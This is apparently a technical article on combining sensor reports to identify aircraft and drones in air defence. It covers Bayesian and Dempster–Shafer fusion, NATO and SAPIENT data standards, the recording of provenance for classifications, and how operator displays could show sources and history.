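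Ralston, an analyst at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, also invented error rates for these four sources to show how a mathematical rule would work. IFF has two possible outputs and each of the other sources has three, which gives 54 combinations. If the sources err independently, the verbal rule would label 55.6 percent of hostile aircraft hostile, along with 1.7 percent of friendly ones. Ralston's method ranks the 54 combinations by how much more likely each is to come from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one, and labels an aircraft hostile only if its combination ranks above a cutoff. With the cutoff that comes closest to matching the verbal rule, the method identifies 55.9 percent of hostile aircraft and mislabels 1.6 percent of friendly ones. That is only slightly better, so the verbal rule is a good one on these figures.

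The verbal rule's veto for IFF is only as reliable as the IFF system, though. Suppose an aircraft gives a friendly reply while the other three sources indicate that it is hostile. In Ralston's invented figures, 10 percent of enemies can produce a friendly reply, which makes this combination 20 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If only 0.1 percent of enemies could do so, it would be five times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. The rule forbids engagement in both cases.

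### Bayesian fusion and NATO's process

Bayesian fusion applies the product rule across sensors instead of across frames. For each sensor's report, it multiplies the odds that the object is an enemy by P(report | enemy)/P(report | friend).

Take a track on which visual identification and radar recognition conflict, again with Ralston's invented figures:

| Report | Probability if friend | Probability if enemy | Ratio |
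|---|---|---|---|
| IFF: no reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Visual: friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Radar recognition: hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Command network: no identity | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

The ratios multiply to 8.1. Two of the sources provide evidence without identifying anything, because friends are more likely than enemies to answer IFF and to be on the network. The calculation assumes the sources are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, the network had relayed an earlier report from the same visual observer.

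NATO has a standard for this kind of calculation, the identification data combining process, also known as STANAG 4162. Standards.ie's *STANAG 4162* (2009) lists the contents of an edition that a newer one has replaced, including a chapter on sources that depend on each other. Bodenmüller and an earlier paper, Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, explain how the process works:

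1. The software associates a source's output with a track.
2. A table of that source's error rates converts the output into a likelihood vector, which is the probability of getting that output from each kind of object the source can distinguish.
3. A second table translates the vector into classes common to all sources, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military. Designers can prepare several versions of it, including one for a jammed radar.
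4. The software multiplies the vectors from all the sources and applies the prior once. The prior is the expected mix of forces in the area.
5. A loss table sets a cost for each wrong identity, and the software recommends the identity with the lowest expected cost.

To see the last two steps at work, suppose it costs 10 to declare a friend hostile or an enemy friendly, 3 to declare an enemy only suspect, and 2 to declare a friend suspect. The four reports in the example then lead to three different recommendations, depending on the traffic:

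| Share of friends in the area | Probability of an enemy | Recommended identity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | Hostile |
| 90% | 47% | Suspect |
| 99% | 8% | Friend |

The verbal rule would allow engagement in all three cases, because radar recognition indicates a hostile object and a friendly visual identification is not a veto. This is the main advantage of the Bayesian method, but it depends on someone estimating the mix of forces correctly, which may be hard at the start of a war.

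A probability of 47 percent, like a running average near 0.5, can come from either weak or contradictory evidence. NATO's process therefore tests for conflict before combining the vectors. It compares them in pairs and flags a pair if a class is very likely in one vector and very unlikely in the other, or if a different class is very likely in each. It can also measure the overall distance between two vectors. In the example, visual identification alone makes "friend" 83 percent likely and radar recognition alone makes "hostile" 86 percent likely, so with thresholds of 80 and 20 percent the software would flag the track. After fusion, another test compares the combined evidence with the prior and flags the object if the evidence strongly supports a class that was hardly expected in the area.

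In Bodenmüller's account, the software summarizes the results of these tests for the operator. Stroscher and Schneider, who built a prototype for a German air-defense control center, write that the process reliably detects inconsistent reports and can bring them to the operator's attention "if desired". So a system could run the tests without showing the operator the results.

There is little public evidence of how well this works. Stroscher and Schneider used simulated and live data but give no error rates. Bodenmüller withholds results because they are restricted, and says only that identifications matched operators' expectations. Those expectations can be wrong, so the match does not show that the identifications were accurate.

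### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

A Bayesian system has to divide all its probability among individual classes. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows a source to assign belief to a set of classes without dividing that belief among them. This suits a radar that can recognize a large aircraft but not its type. The radar might assign 0.8 to the set {airliner, bomber} and the other 0.2 to "any class". These numbers are called masses, and each source's masses add up to 1.

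Suppose a camera puts 0.6 on "airliner" and 0.4 on "any class". To combine the reports, the software multiplies every mass from the radar by every mass from the camera and gives each product to the classes that the two sets have in common:

- "Airliner" gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.6.
- {airliner, bomber} gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.
- "Any class" gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The result gives each class a range. The lower end, called belief, is the mass assigned specifically to that class. The upper end, called plausibility, is all the mass compatible with it. For "bomber" the range runs from 0 to 0.4, because no mass specifically supports a bomber and 0.4 of the mass does not rule one out. For "airliner" it runs from 0.6 to 1. Bayesian fusion would give each class a single number, which would depend partly on the prior.

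Sometimes the two sets have no class in common, as when one source supports "airliner" and the other "fighter". The total of all such products is the conflict, *K*. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − *K*, so that the masses again add up to 1:

*m*(*A*) = [Σ *m₁*(*B*) × *m₂*(*C*), over all *B* and *C* whose overlap is exactly *A*] / (1 − *K*).

If *K* is small, the division hardly matters. If *K* is close to 1, a tiny amount of agreement becomes the whole answer.

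### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed this out in 1979 with an example about two doctors. In terms of sensors, suppose a camera gives "airliner" 0.99 and "drone" 0.01, and a signals receiver gives "fighter" 0.99 and "drone" 0.01. There are four products:

| | Receiver: fighter (0.99) | Receiver: drone (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: airliner (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
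| Camera: drone (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, drone |

The conflict is 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001, the mass on "drone", by 1 − 0.9999, which is also 0.0001. "Drone" therefore gets a combined mass of 1, even though each sensor gave it only 0.01.

As Farrell notes, switching to Bayes' rule gives the same answer to Zadeh's problem, because the camera gives "fighter" a probability of exactly zero and the receiver gives "airliner" exactly zero. Multiplying by zero eliminates a class regardless of the other evidence. If both zeros were justified, a drone really would be the only listed class left, even if it had seemed unlikely.

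Defenders of Dempster's rule therefore blame the inputs. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, cites a 2005 paper in which Rolf Haenni attributed the strange result to how Zadeh modeled the situation. The guide reworks the example by assuming that each doctor considered only two of the three possibilities and that one doctor or the other is right. With sensors in place of the doctors, the reworked example assigns 0.9801 of the mass to "airliner or fighter" and only 0.0001 to "drone".

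A smaller change has a similar effect. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of failure, in which case its report means nothing. Each then puts 0.01 on "any class" and reduces its other masses by 1 percent. Dempster's rule now gives "airliner" and "fighter" 0.49 each, and "drone" 0.015 instead of 1. This seems the best defense of the rule, since no real sensor is infallible, but it also means designers can't safely leave out the allowance for failure.

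Critics would rather replace Dempster's rule. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han designed a circuit in which the currents through three lights represented the masses, using 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. With both halves of the circuit switched on, the shares of the current were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, close to a simple average, and the researchers concluded that the rule is inconsistent with physical fusion. The experiment is weak evidence against the rule because currents in such a circuit add, so the result was bound to favor averaging, and it has no bearing on what two reports imply about an aircraft.

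*A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several alternatives on the same 0.9 and 0.1 version. This is how they treat the sensor example, with 0.99 and 0.01:

| Method | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Discarded | Drone 1 |
| Transferable belief model | Goes to "none of the listed classes" | None of these 0.9999, drone 0.0001 |
| Yager's rule | Goes to "any class" | Any class 0.9999, drone 0.0001 |
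| Dubois and Prade's rule | Goes to "one or the other" | Airliner or fighter 0.9801, each other pair 0.0099, drone 0.0001 |
| PCR6 | Goes back to the classes that produced it | Airliner and fighter 0.4999 each, drone 0.0003 |
| Averaging | Does not arise | Airliner and fighter 0.495 each, drone 0.01 |

Researchers are still proposing new rules for combining conflicting sensor reports, and *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) tests one on a case of this type.

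The alternatives all avoid certainty about the drone, but they have drawbacks. Averaging can't build confidence when independent sensors or frames agree. The transferable belief model, which Farrell uses, treats the conflict as a sign that the true class is missing from the list. That is useful when a new kind of drone appears, but a radar report of a fighter wrongly assigned to an airliner's track would produce the same conflict of 0.9999.

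The choice of rule should depend on the cause of the conflict, as it partly does in Farrell's method. When the evidence clearly belongs to the track, the method combines reports as in Dempster's rule, but without discarding the conflict. When that is in doubt, it switches to a rule that assumes only that at least one source is right. For the airliner and the fighter, this second rule gives nearly all the mass to "airliner or fighter". The method can also report a broader class, such as "aircraft", when the evidence does not support a specific one.

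### Keeping the conflict as an alarm

Two tracks can both appear on the screen as "drone, 1.00". On one, the camera and the receiver each reported a drone with certainty, so *K* is 0. The other is Zadeh's case, where *K* is 0.9999. An operator should treat them very differently, but Dempster's rule discards *K*, the number that distinguishes them. The software has to calculate *K* to apply the rule, so keeping it would take almost no extra computation.

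A warning light that comes on when *K* passes a threshold would be a poor use of *K*. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks why a system should accept a result when *K* is 0.6999 and reject it when *K* is 0.7001. More seriously, *K* can be high when the sources agree. Martin, in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, argues that it is not really a measure of conflict. If two sensors both give "drone" 0.5 and "bird" 0.5, *K* is 0.5. Twelve identical reports of 0.9 and 0.1 have a *K* of 0.72, which would set off an alarm at 0.70. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, propose a method that accounts for how much the reports differ.

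The pairwise tests in NATO's process avoid this problem because identical reports can't trigger them. Unlike a single total, they also show which two sources conflict. In Zadeh's case, a useful display would show "camera: airliner 0.99" and "signals receiver: fighter 0.99" beside the combined class, "drone, 1.00". An operator who saw the two sensor lines might suspect a second aircraft on the same bearing, which the combined class alone would not suggest.

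### Measured results with drones

Most public measurements come from drone detection. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting and tracking drones, describes a system tested on the Halmstad drone dataset. Its F1 score ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 with a thermal camera and from 0.69 to 0.86 with a visible-light camera, depending on distance. With a microphone, it was 0.93. Combining the sensors reduced false alarms.

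Sensors are often much better at detecting a drone than at identifying its type. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a system that recognizes drones by their radio signals. On the public DroneRF dataset, it missed 13 of 1,776 recording windows that contained a drone and raised false alarms in 14 of 384 that did not, for an F1 score of 0.99. It sorted the recordings into four classes with 65 percent accuracy. Even after improvements, the error rate between two drone models, the Bebop and the AR, was 39 percent. Such a classifier could help determine whether a small object is a drone or a bird, but not which drone it is when a camera and a radar disagree.

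Other researchers have reported far higher accuracy on the same dataset, DroneRF. *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025) cites a review in which neural networks identified the drone type with over 94 percent accuracy. The results may differ because the researchers used different models or divided the recordings differently between training and testing. Either way, a designer who copied the higher figure into a table of error rates might give the radio classifier far too much weight.

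*DroneShield-AI* also shows how a dataset can make a sensor seem more accurate than it is. Its acoustic classifier reached 98 percent accuracy, but the recordings with drones came from different sources than those without, so a model could score well by recognizing the source of the recording instead of the sound of a drone. The system's sensor-fusion software passed 331 tests, which can show that the code performs the intended calculation but not that its results are correct. The paper gives no accuracy for the fused result.

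*Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) tested a radar and a directional microphone outdoors and found that combining them improved performance. The paper notes that radar tends to mistake birds for drones. A radio receiver should help with that, since birds do not transmit. But a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting would seem like a bird to both the radar and the receiver, so they would agree on the wrong classification.

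Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system resolves conflicts, because sensors agree about most objects. Suppose two sensors agree on 95 percent of objects and are right about 99 percent of those. If the fused system is 96 percent accurate overall, it is right about only 39 percent of the objects on which they disagree. Test results would be more useful to air defense if they included accuracy on those objects as a separate figure.

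## Recording which sensor supplied each part of a classification

To judge a conflict between sensors, an operator needs to know which sensors contributed to a track's class, and when. The provenance of a class is the record of every sensor, algorithm and person that supplied evidence for it. Without this record, software can interpret a lack of reports from a broken sensor as an empty sky, treat an old report as new, or count the same report twice. Public data standards include different parts of the record.

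### What provenance includes

The provenance of a classification records which sensor and software produced it, and when. This is different from a confidence score or an explanation of the classifier's reasoning. Suppose software labels an object in a camera image "drone, 0.94". The confidence score is 0.94, and a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the label would be an explanation. The provenance is that camera 2 took the image at 14:02:07 and version 3.1 of the classifier produced the label. If the camera's picture froze a minute ago, the score and the heat map will look as convincing as ever, and only the provenance can reveal the problem. Provenance can't establish that a label is right, but it helps an operator work out what to check.

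A minimal record for each contribution has six fields:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Looking up the right error rates and recognizing two reports from one source |
| Algorithm version | Finding every label that a faulty classifier produced |
| Time of measurement | Calculating how old the evidence is |
| Output | Recomputing the track class, preferably from the scores for all classes |
| Sensor health | Interpreting a strange or missing report |
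| Human override | Separating a person's decision from the machine's, with the name, time and reason |

Recording the algorithm version matters because an update can change a classifier's error rates. Suppose version 3.1 labels 95 percent of drones correctly and mislabels 1 percent of birds as drones. A "drone" label then multiplies the odds that the object is a drone rather than a bird by 95. If version 3.2 still labels 95 percent of drones correctly but mislabels 10 percent of birds, the same label multiplies the odds by only 9.5. Without a record of the version, fusion software may use the wrong number.

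### The three meanings of silence

Suppose a camera detects a small object that is equally likely to be a drone or a bird, and a radio receiver reports nothing. The receiver may have listened in the right direction and found nothing, it may not have been listening there, or it may be broken. In the first case, if the receiver normally detects 80 percent of drones, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a drone by 0.2 and cuts the probability from 50 to 17 percent. In the other two cases, the probability should stay at 50 percent because the lack of a report is not evidence.

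The same applies to an unanswered IFF challenge. It means much less if the ship's own IFF equipment is faulty, as it was aboard the US cruiser Gettysburg when the ship shot down an American fighter in 2024.

SAPIENT, a British standard for sensor networks, has several messages that help separate these cases. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) defines version 7, the direct predecessor of the current standard. It requires each sensor to send regular status reports and recommends at least one every 60 seconds. The report gives the sensor's condition as OK, warning, error, tamper or goodbye (about to disconnect). It can also give the sensor's field of view and any areas hidden behind obstacles. Fusion software can ask a steerable camera to look at a particular place, and the camera returns either a detection or the reply "Nothing found".

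These messages are better at showing that a sensor was broken than that the object was outside its field of view, because the sensor's condition is a required field and its field of view is optional. If a sensor fails just after sending a status report, the software may not register the failure for a minute.

sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes a trial in which mock attackers simulated tampering with several sensors to open a blind spot along a fence. The fusion software detected the lost coverage and redirected the remaining cameras and radars to the gap. The trial shows that the function works, but a single staged attack isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

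A working sensor pointed at an object can still fail to report it. In a SAPIENT network, the fusion software can tell a sensor to ignore a region, report only certain classes, or raise its detection threshold, so an operator may need to know a sensor's current instructions as well as its health. A parked vehicle may also gradually merge into what the sensor treats as background, in which case the sensor should report it as "lostInView".

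SAPIENT's message format leaves out fields whose value is zero, so a radar that calculated a probability of zero for "drone" could look like one that calculated no probability. Marshall and colleagues warn developers that a missing value may be a zero.

The system also has to keep sensor status records long enough for an operator to check whether a camera was working when it supplied a label, say ten minutes ago, that the track still carries. SAPIENT requires the system's database to keep at least the latest status information, and treats older status reports as optional material for diagnosing faults. An operator can't make this check if the system keeps only the required minimum.

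### Old evidence that looks current

Suppose a camera and a radar have both just examined an aircraft. The camera gives "fighter" a score of 0.8 and the radar gives it 0.3. A signals receiver gave it 0.9, but that was 40 seconds ago. If the prior odds are even, and the scores are calibrated and independent, multiplying the odds gives

(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 15.4,

which is a probability of 94 percent. Without the signals report, the odds are 1.7 and the probability is 63 percent. An operator who sees only "fighter, 94%" can't tell that the oldest report accounts for most of the confidence.

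It doesn't follow that the software should drop the old report, because 94 percent is still right if the track is unbroken and no other aircraft has come near it. But suppose another aircraft crossed the track 20 seconds ago, and there is now a 50 percent chance that the signals report belongs to that one. A report about a different aircraft is equally likely whether or not this one is a fighter, so the signals report now multiplies the odds by

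(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3

instead of 9. The result is 80 percent.

The software needs the track's history as well as the time of the report. A simpler rule that discarded everything older than, say, 30 seconds would throw away good evidence on an unbroken track and keep a 25-second-old report from before the crossing.

The record also needs the time when the sensor collected its evidence. The timestamp that SAPIENT requires in every message is the time of sending. If a sensor takes several seconds to process an image, its report will seem newer than the evidence in it. A sensor can declare its maximum delay in advance, but this is optional.

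A viewer can also mistake a current value for a stale one. SAPIENT allows a sensor to send some values, such as its detection confidence, only when they change. A value that arrived 40 seconds ago may therefore be supported by measurements made throughout those 40 seconds. To show whether a value is current, the display would need the time of the sensor's last measurement as well as the time of its last message.

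Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI Metadata*, a guide to software for watching surveillance video, describes a list of the targets that a detection algorithm has found. A target stays on the list while the video stream is connected, even after it leaves the picture. This helps operators find a target again, but an operator who reads the list without watching the video could mistake an old target for a current one. Showing the time since each target's last detection would prevent this.

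### Counting the same report twice

Suppose a ship's camera gives "drone" a probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The ship sends this result over a data link to a partner, whose software adopts it and sends it back as part of the partner's own track. If the first ship's software treats the returned report as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 94 percent. Another round trip makes the odds 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent, although there has been no new observation of the object.

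If the partner had instead used its own camera and independently reached 0.8, 94 percent would be correct. The incoming message could be "drone, 0.8" in both cases, so the software can't determine whether to multiply the scores unless the message includes where the partner's score came from.

Partners often add evidence of their own, which makes the correction harder. Suppose the partner combines the first ship's camera odds of 4 with its own radar odds of 2 and sends back fused odds of 8. The first ship should divide out the 4 it already has and multiply its own odds by the remaining 2, which gives 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Multiplying by the full 8 would give 32 to 1, or 97 percent. To make the correction, the first ship's software needs a record showing that the partner's estimate includes its own camera report and what odds that report contributed.

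SAPIENT supports this with two optional lists of links. A fused detection can list the individual detections that went into it, and each original detection can point to the fused one. Each link must include the source's ID and the detected object's ID, but the time is optional. An object keeps its ID for as long as the sensor tracks it, so a link without a time identifies the sensor's track but not the particular report. If the camera's label changed from "bird" to "drone" during the track, the link would not show which label the partner used.

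When the origin of a report is unknown, software can use only the stronger of two matching reports as a precaution. In the first example, this correctly keeps the probability at 80 percent. But it also leaves out the partner's evidence when the partner observed the object independently.

People can create the same loop. An operator might see the machine's "drone" label, agree with it, and enter "drone" by hand. If a partner's software then treats the entry as a visual identification, it counts the original label twice. This is a good reason to record what an override relied on, as well as who made it.

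### What the data standards carry

MISB ST 0903, from the US Motion Imagery Standards Board, covers moving targets that software finds in video. The table compares it with SAPIENT version 7 and with Lattice, a command system from the US defense company Anduril. The table has an extra row for links to earlier evidence, because software needs these links to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

| | MISB ST 0903 | SAPIENT version 7 | Lattice |
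|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Source system | Sensor ID | Name of the data source |
| Algorithm version | Name and version | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Time | First and latest observation | Time of sending | Latest update from the source |
| Output | Class and confidence | Classes, with optional confidence | Category and disposition |
| Sensor health | No dedicated field | Regular status reports | Held in the sensor's own entry |
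| Human override | No dedicated field | No field for overriding a class | Latest override of each field |
| Links to earlier evidence | No dedicated field | Optional, in both directions | Correlation with other entries |

Of the three, ST 0903 is the best at recording algorithms. *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a list of ST 0903 fields from the software company ImpleoTV, includes the tracking algorithm, its confidence, and the start and end times of the track. Each target refers to an algorithm definition stored once per message, and ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* describes an automatic check that the definition exists.

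The same check compares the number of targets the algorithm detected with the number it reported, which helps in interpreting missing reports. A message with zero detections indicates that the algorithm ran and found nothing, while one with 50 detections and 20 reports indicates that it left out 30.

Software can drop fields that a standard includes. RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a guide to a programming library for video data, lists the parts of ST 0903 that the library supports. These include each target's confidence and class, but not the algorithm definitions or the tracker's times. A system that relied on this library alone would lose two of the six fields in the minimal record, even though its messages would follow a standard that includes both.

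NATO's STANAG 4676 is a standard for exchanging tracks from intelligence and surveillance sensors. NATO (2014) lists the contents of the standard's technical document, which include notes on implementing a "Lineage Class". The name suggests that the class records the data or earlier tracks that a track came from, which software needs to avoid double counting. The contents list does not define the class or show whether the standard covers algorithm versions, sensor health or overrides. NATO issued a newer edition in March 2022.

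SAPIENT is stronger on sensor health. The UK adopted it in 2019 as its standard for counter-drone systems, and according to sUAS News, NATO was considering it for ratification in 2026. SAPIENT sensors transmit processed results instead of raw data, according to *SAPIENT Proto Files* by Dstl, the British defense laboratory that developed the standard. A sensor can attach a link to an image, but if it doesn't, the fusion software has only the reported output.

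That output may lack detail. In version 7, a sensor can send a confidence score for only its most likely class, which hides any other class that scored almost as high. The only version number it has to supply is the interface document's, so its classifier's version may be missing. A unit that contains both a camera and a radar can register under one ID, so its reports may not show which of the two produced a label.

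Version 7 lets a person join the network as a source, alongside cameras and radars, so a lookout's report can have its own ID and time. But this only adds another report, and does not record that somebody overruled the machine.

The British Standards Institution took over the standard in 2023 as BSI Flex 335, and Dstl's *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024) describes a second version with two additions that affect provenance. Networks can now form a hierarchy, in which reports may pass through several layers of fusion. This creates more opportunities to count evidence twice, so the links to original detections matter more. Users can also define their own list of classes while the system is running, so a complete record would include which list was in use when a sensor supplied its label. Designers should check the current edition before relying on the SAPIENT column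 in the table.

Lattice, for example, is a current command system that stores each track, sensor or other object as an "entity". Anduril's *Get entity* lists the parts of an entity, including one provenance component for its "primary" data source and another for overrides. The health component covers only the health that an entity reports about itself, so software would have to look up the radar's own entity to find out whether the radar behind a track is working.

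Anduril's Lattice has two protections against old data. The Docs.rs documentation for a Lattice programming kit, *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, explains that Lattice accepts an update to an entity only if the source's timestamp is later than the stored one, so a delayed message can't replace a newer one. Each entity also has an expiry time, less than 30 days ahead, after which Lattice deletes it.

Both protections apply to the whole entity, so a fresh radar position can give a track a new timestamp and a later expiry time even if the track's class comes from much older evidence. The first protection also depends on accurate clocks. If a source's clock ran 40 seconds fast and a technician then corrected it, Lattice would reject that source's updates to existing entities for the next 40 seconds.

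Lattice is the only one of the three with a full mechanism for overrides. Anduril's *Override entity components* gives the example of an automated surveillance tower that publishes a track with an unknown disposition, Lattice's term for identity in this field. An operator judges the track suspect and overrides the value. Lattice lays the new value over the old one without changing the source data, and reapplies it each time the source sends an update. This keeps the next machine output from replacing the operator's decision, but it also means that "suspect" will stay on the screen if the tower later classifies the track as friendly.

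Anduril treats an override as a statement that the user is certain, so an operator who is only fairly sure must either overstate their certainty or leave the machine's value unchanged. Software services can also make overrides, but the provenance can include a user's email address or a system's identifier, which lets readers tell a person from a program.

Lattice keeps only the latest override provenance for each field. Suppose one operator changes a track from unknown to suspect, and another later changes it to hostile. The record then lists only the second operator, and the first decision is lost. If two operators override the same field at the same moment, Lattice keeps the last write. One might have chosen "friend" and the other "hostile", but the stored value would not show that they disagreed.

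### Ways to show the sources

SAPIENT is partly intended to reduce operators' workload by sending them conclusions instead of raw data. sUAS News cites research in which people became slower to notice suspicious events and more likely to miss them after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Showing the sources of every class would add back some of that workload, and how much depends on the format.

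Take the possible fighter again, and suppose that the ship's IFF equipment is out of order. A table of sources might look like this:

| Source | Score for "fighter" | Age | Health | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 1 s | OK | 79% |
| Radar | 0.3 | 4 s | OK | 97% |
| Signals receiver | 0.9 | 40 s | OK | 63% |
| IFF | None | None | Fault | 94% |

The most compact alternative is a strip of icons beside the track symbol, each labeled with the age of its evidence: camera 1, radar 4, signals 40, and a crossed-out icon for IFF. An operator could quickly see that the signals evidence is old and IFF is broken. The strip would need different marks for a sensor that found nothing and a sensor that did not look, because a blank space could mean either. It would not show that the radar evidence counts against "fighter". Placing the icons for and against the class on opposite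 sides of a line would show this without using color, which already indicates identity on military symbols.

A table has room for the scores and the full record, but it takes longer to read and covers part of the screen, so it is better suited to a single track the operator has selected. Haivision's software shows the algorithm's name and version, the source system, and each target's label and confidence. If several algorithms have processed the same video, the operator picks one from a menu. The menu keeps the panel small, but anyone comparing two algorithms has to remember the first one's results while reading the second's. When the evidence conflicts, showing the sources side by side would be better.

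The last column of the example table shows the estimate recomputed with one source left out. It is the most direct guide to what the operator should check. Removing the signals report lowers the estimate from 94 to 63 percent, much more than removing the camera does, so the operator should try to get a fresh signals report first. Removing the radar raises the estimate, so the radar is the source that disagrees.

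Recomputing the estimate without each source works less well when the sources are all very confident. If three independent sensors each give "fighter" a probability of 0.99, leaving out any one still gives 0.9999, so none seems to matter. Showing the change in the odds would help, since removing a sensor divides the odds by 99.

Double counting is a more serious problem for this method. Suppose one camera report of 0.8 appears three times because it came back twice over the data link. The combined estimate is 98.5 percent, and leaving out any single copy gives 94 percent. The class depends entirely on one camera, but an operator would reasonably conclude that it does not depend on any one source. The software should leave out together all reports that came from the same measurement, which in this case would return the estimate to the prior of 50 percent.

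## What the history of a classification adds to the current estimate

Even when the display shows the sources, an operator may want to know what a track's class was a minute ago. Software often fails to combine the past reports on real tracks correctly, and sometimes the history is the only sign of this. When the software has combined them correctly, the current estimate already contains everything they imply about the class. The history then adds nothing, which is a strong argument against using screen space for it.

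### The case against showing history

Suppose an object is equally likely to be a drone or an airliner, and a sensor recognizes either one correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Each "drone" report multiplies the odds of a drone by 4, and each "airliner" report divides them by 4. A track with a single "drone" report and a track with the reports "airliner", "drone" and "drone" both have odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. The next report will change both estimates by the same factor, so the second track's extra reports add no information about the class beyond the current estimate.

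The same holds for any decision problem in which noisy observations are the only evidence about the true state of the world. The "belief" in such a problem is the probability of each possible state, given all the observations so far. Krishnamurthy's *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) presents the theorem that the best action depends on past observations only through the current belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits the idea to a 1965 paper by Åström. The latest observation alone is not enough, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) points out, but the belief summarizes the history without loss. The theorem therefore supports showing a well-combined estimate rather than the latest frame label.

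It might seem that the history should at least help an operator decide whether to wait for another look. Under the theorem's assumptions, it doesn't. Say that shooting down an airliner has a cost of 100 and letting a drone through has a cost of 20. At 0.80, firing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and holding fire has an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 = 16. One more look from the same sensor has two possible results:

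- "Drone", with a probability of 0.68. The estimate rises to 0.94 and the captain should fire.
- "Airliner", with a probability of 0.32. The estimate falls to 0.50 and the captain should hold fire.

With the extra look, the expected cost falls to 0.04 × 100 + 0.16 × 20 = 7.2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than 8.8. This calculation uses the current estimate, the sensor's error rates and the costs, but nothing from earlier in the track.

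The argument has three premises:

- The object's class is fixed, or the software knows how likely it is to change.
- Every report concerns the object that the track now follows.
- The error model is right, including how far one error makes another more likely.

Evidence from weather forecasting suggests that history adds little under roughly these conditions. Forecasters often see several successive forecasts for the same day, and some expect any trend in them to continue. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, tested this expectation on 2,070 days of temperature forecasts, all from one unchanged computer model. Extrapolating the trend had little value, and how much successive forecasts disagreed only weakly predicted how accurate the latest one was.

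Showing a history may even mislead people. *Forecasting forecasts* describes a "trend effect", in which people who see a revised probability expect further revisions in the same direction. An operator who sees the probability of "drone" rise from 0.50 to 0.65 to 0.80 may already think of it as 0.95.

Weather forecasters have a large advantage over a tracking system, though, because Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts for Friday in Boston are certain to be about the same place and day.

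### Two tracks at 0.80

Two tracks both read "drone, 0.80". Track A has read that for 40 seconds. Track B read "airliner" until three seconds ago, with only 0.01 for "drone". If all three premises hold, the operator should treat the tracks identically. Relaxing the premises one at a time gives good reasons to treat them differently.

The current estimate assumes that every report concerns the same object. On Track B, the odds of a drone rose from 1:99 to 4:1 in the last three seconds, so the reports from that period multiplied the odds by 396. If the track has jumped to another aircraft, the older reports are about a different object and the software should leave them out. With even prior odds, the probability that the new object is a drone is then 99.7 percent.

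Usually nobody knows whether a track has jumped to another object. Suppose another aircraft, equally likely to be a drone or an airliner, has just passed close to Track B. Before the label changed, the chance that the track had jumped to that aircraft was 10 percent. The new reports are much more likely if the track jumped than if it still follows the original object, which was almost certainly an airliner. Bayes' rule therefore raises the chance of a jump to 82 percent and the chance that the track now follows a drone to 96 percent.

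A swap also affects the other track. The airliner is still flying, possibly under a label the software gave the drone. The crew of the Vincennes faced a related problem when an airliner's first track number passed to a different aircraft.

The error model may also be wrong. Perhaps glare on the lens made every frame in those three seconds look like a drone. In that case the new reports are worthless and the probability of a drone is still about 0.01. So Track B's 0.80 should be either 0.01 or 0.997, depending on what caused the change.

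Track A's steadiness should not reassure the operator much either. Each independent report from the sensor in the example multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so the estimate could not stay at 0.80 while such reports were arriving. Either the sensor has stopped reporting, or it is producing near copies of one view that the software rightly ignores, or the number is an average and not a Bayesian estimate. In the first two cases, waiting another three seconds probably won't help. On Track B, new evidence is coming in quickly, and a few more seconds may settle whether glare caused the change. How much waiting helps depends on how informative the next look will be, and when the operator doesn't know that, the recent history is a good guide.

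The premise of a fixed class is the safest of the three, because an airliner can't turn into a drone. But the captain's decision depends on more than the class. Two aircraft might both be classified as "fighter, 0.80" when one has flown a steady patrol for ten minutes and the other has just turned toward the ship and switched on its radar. The class estimate should be the same for both, but the second aircraft is more alarming.

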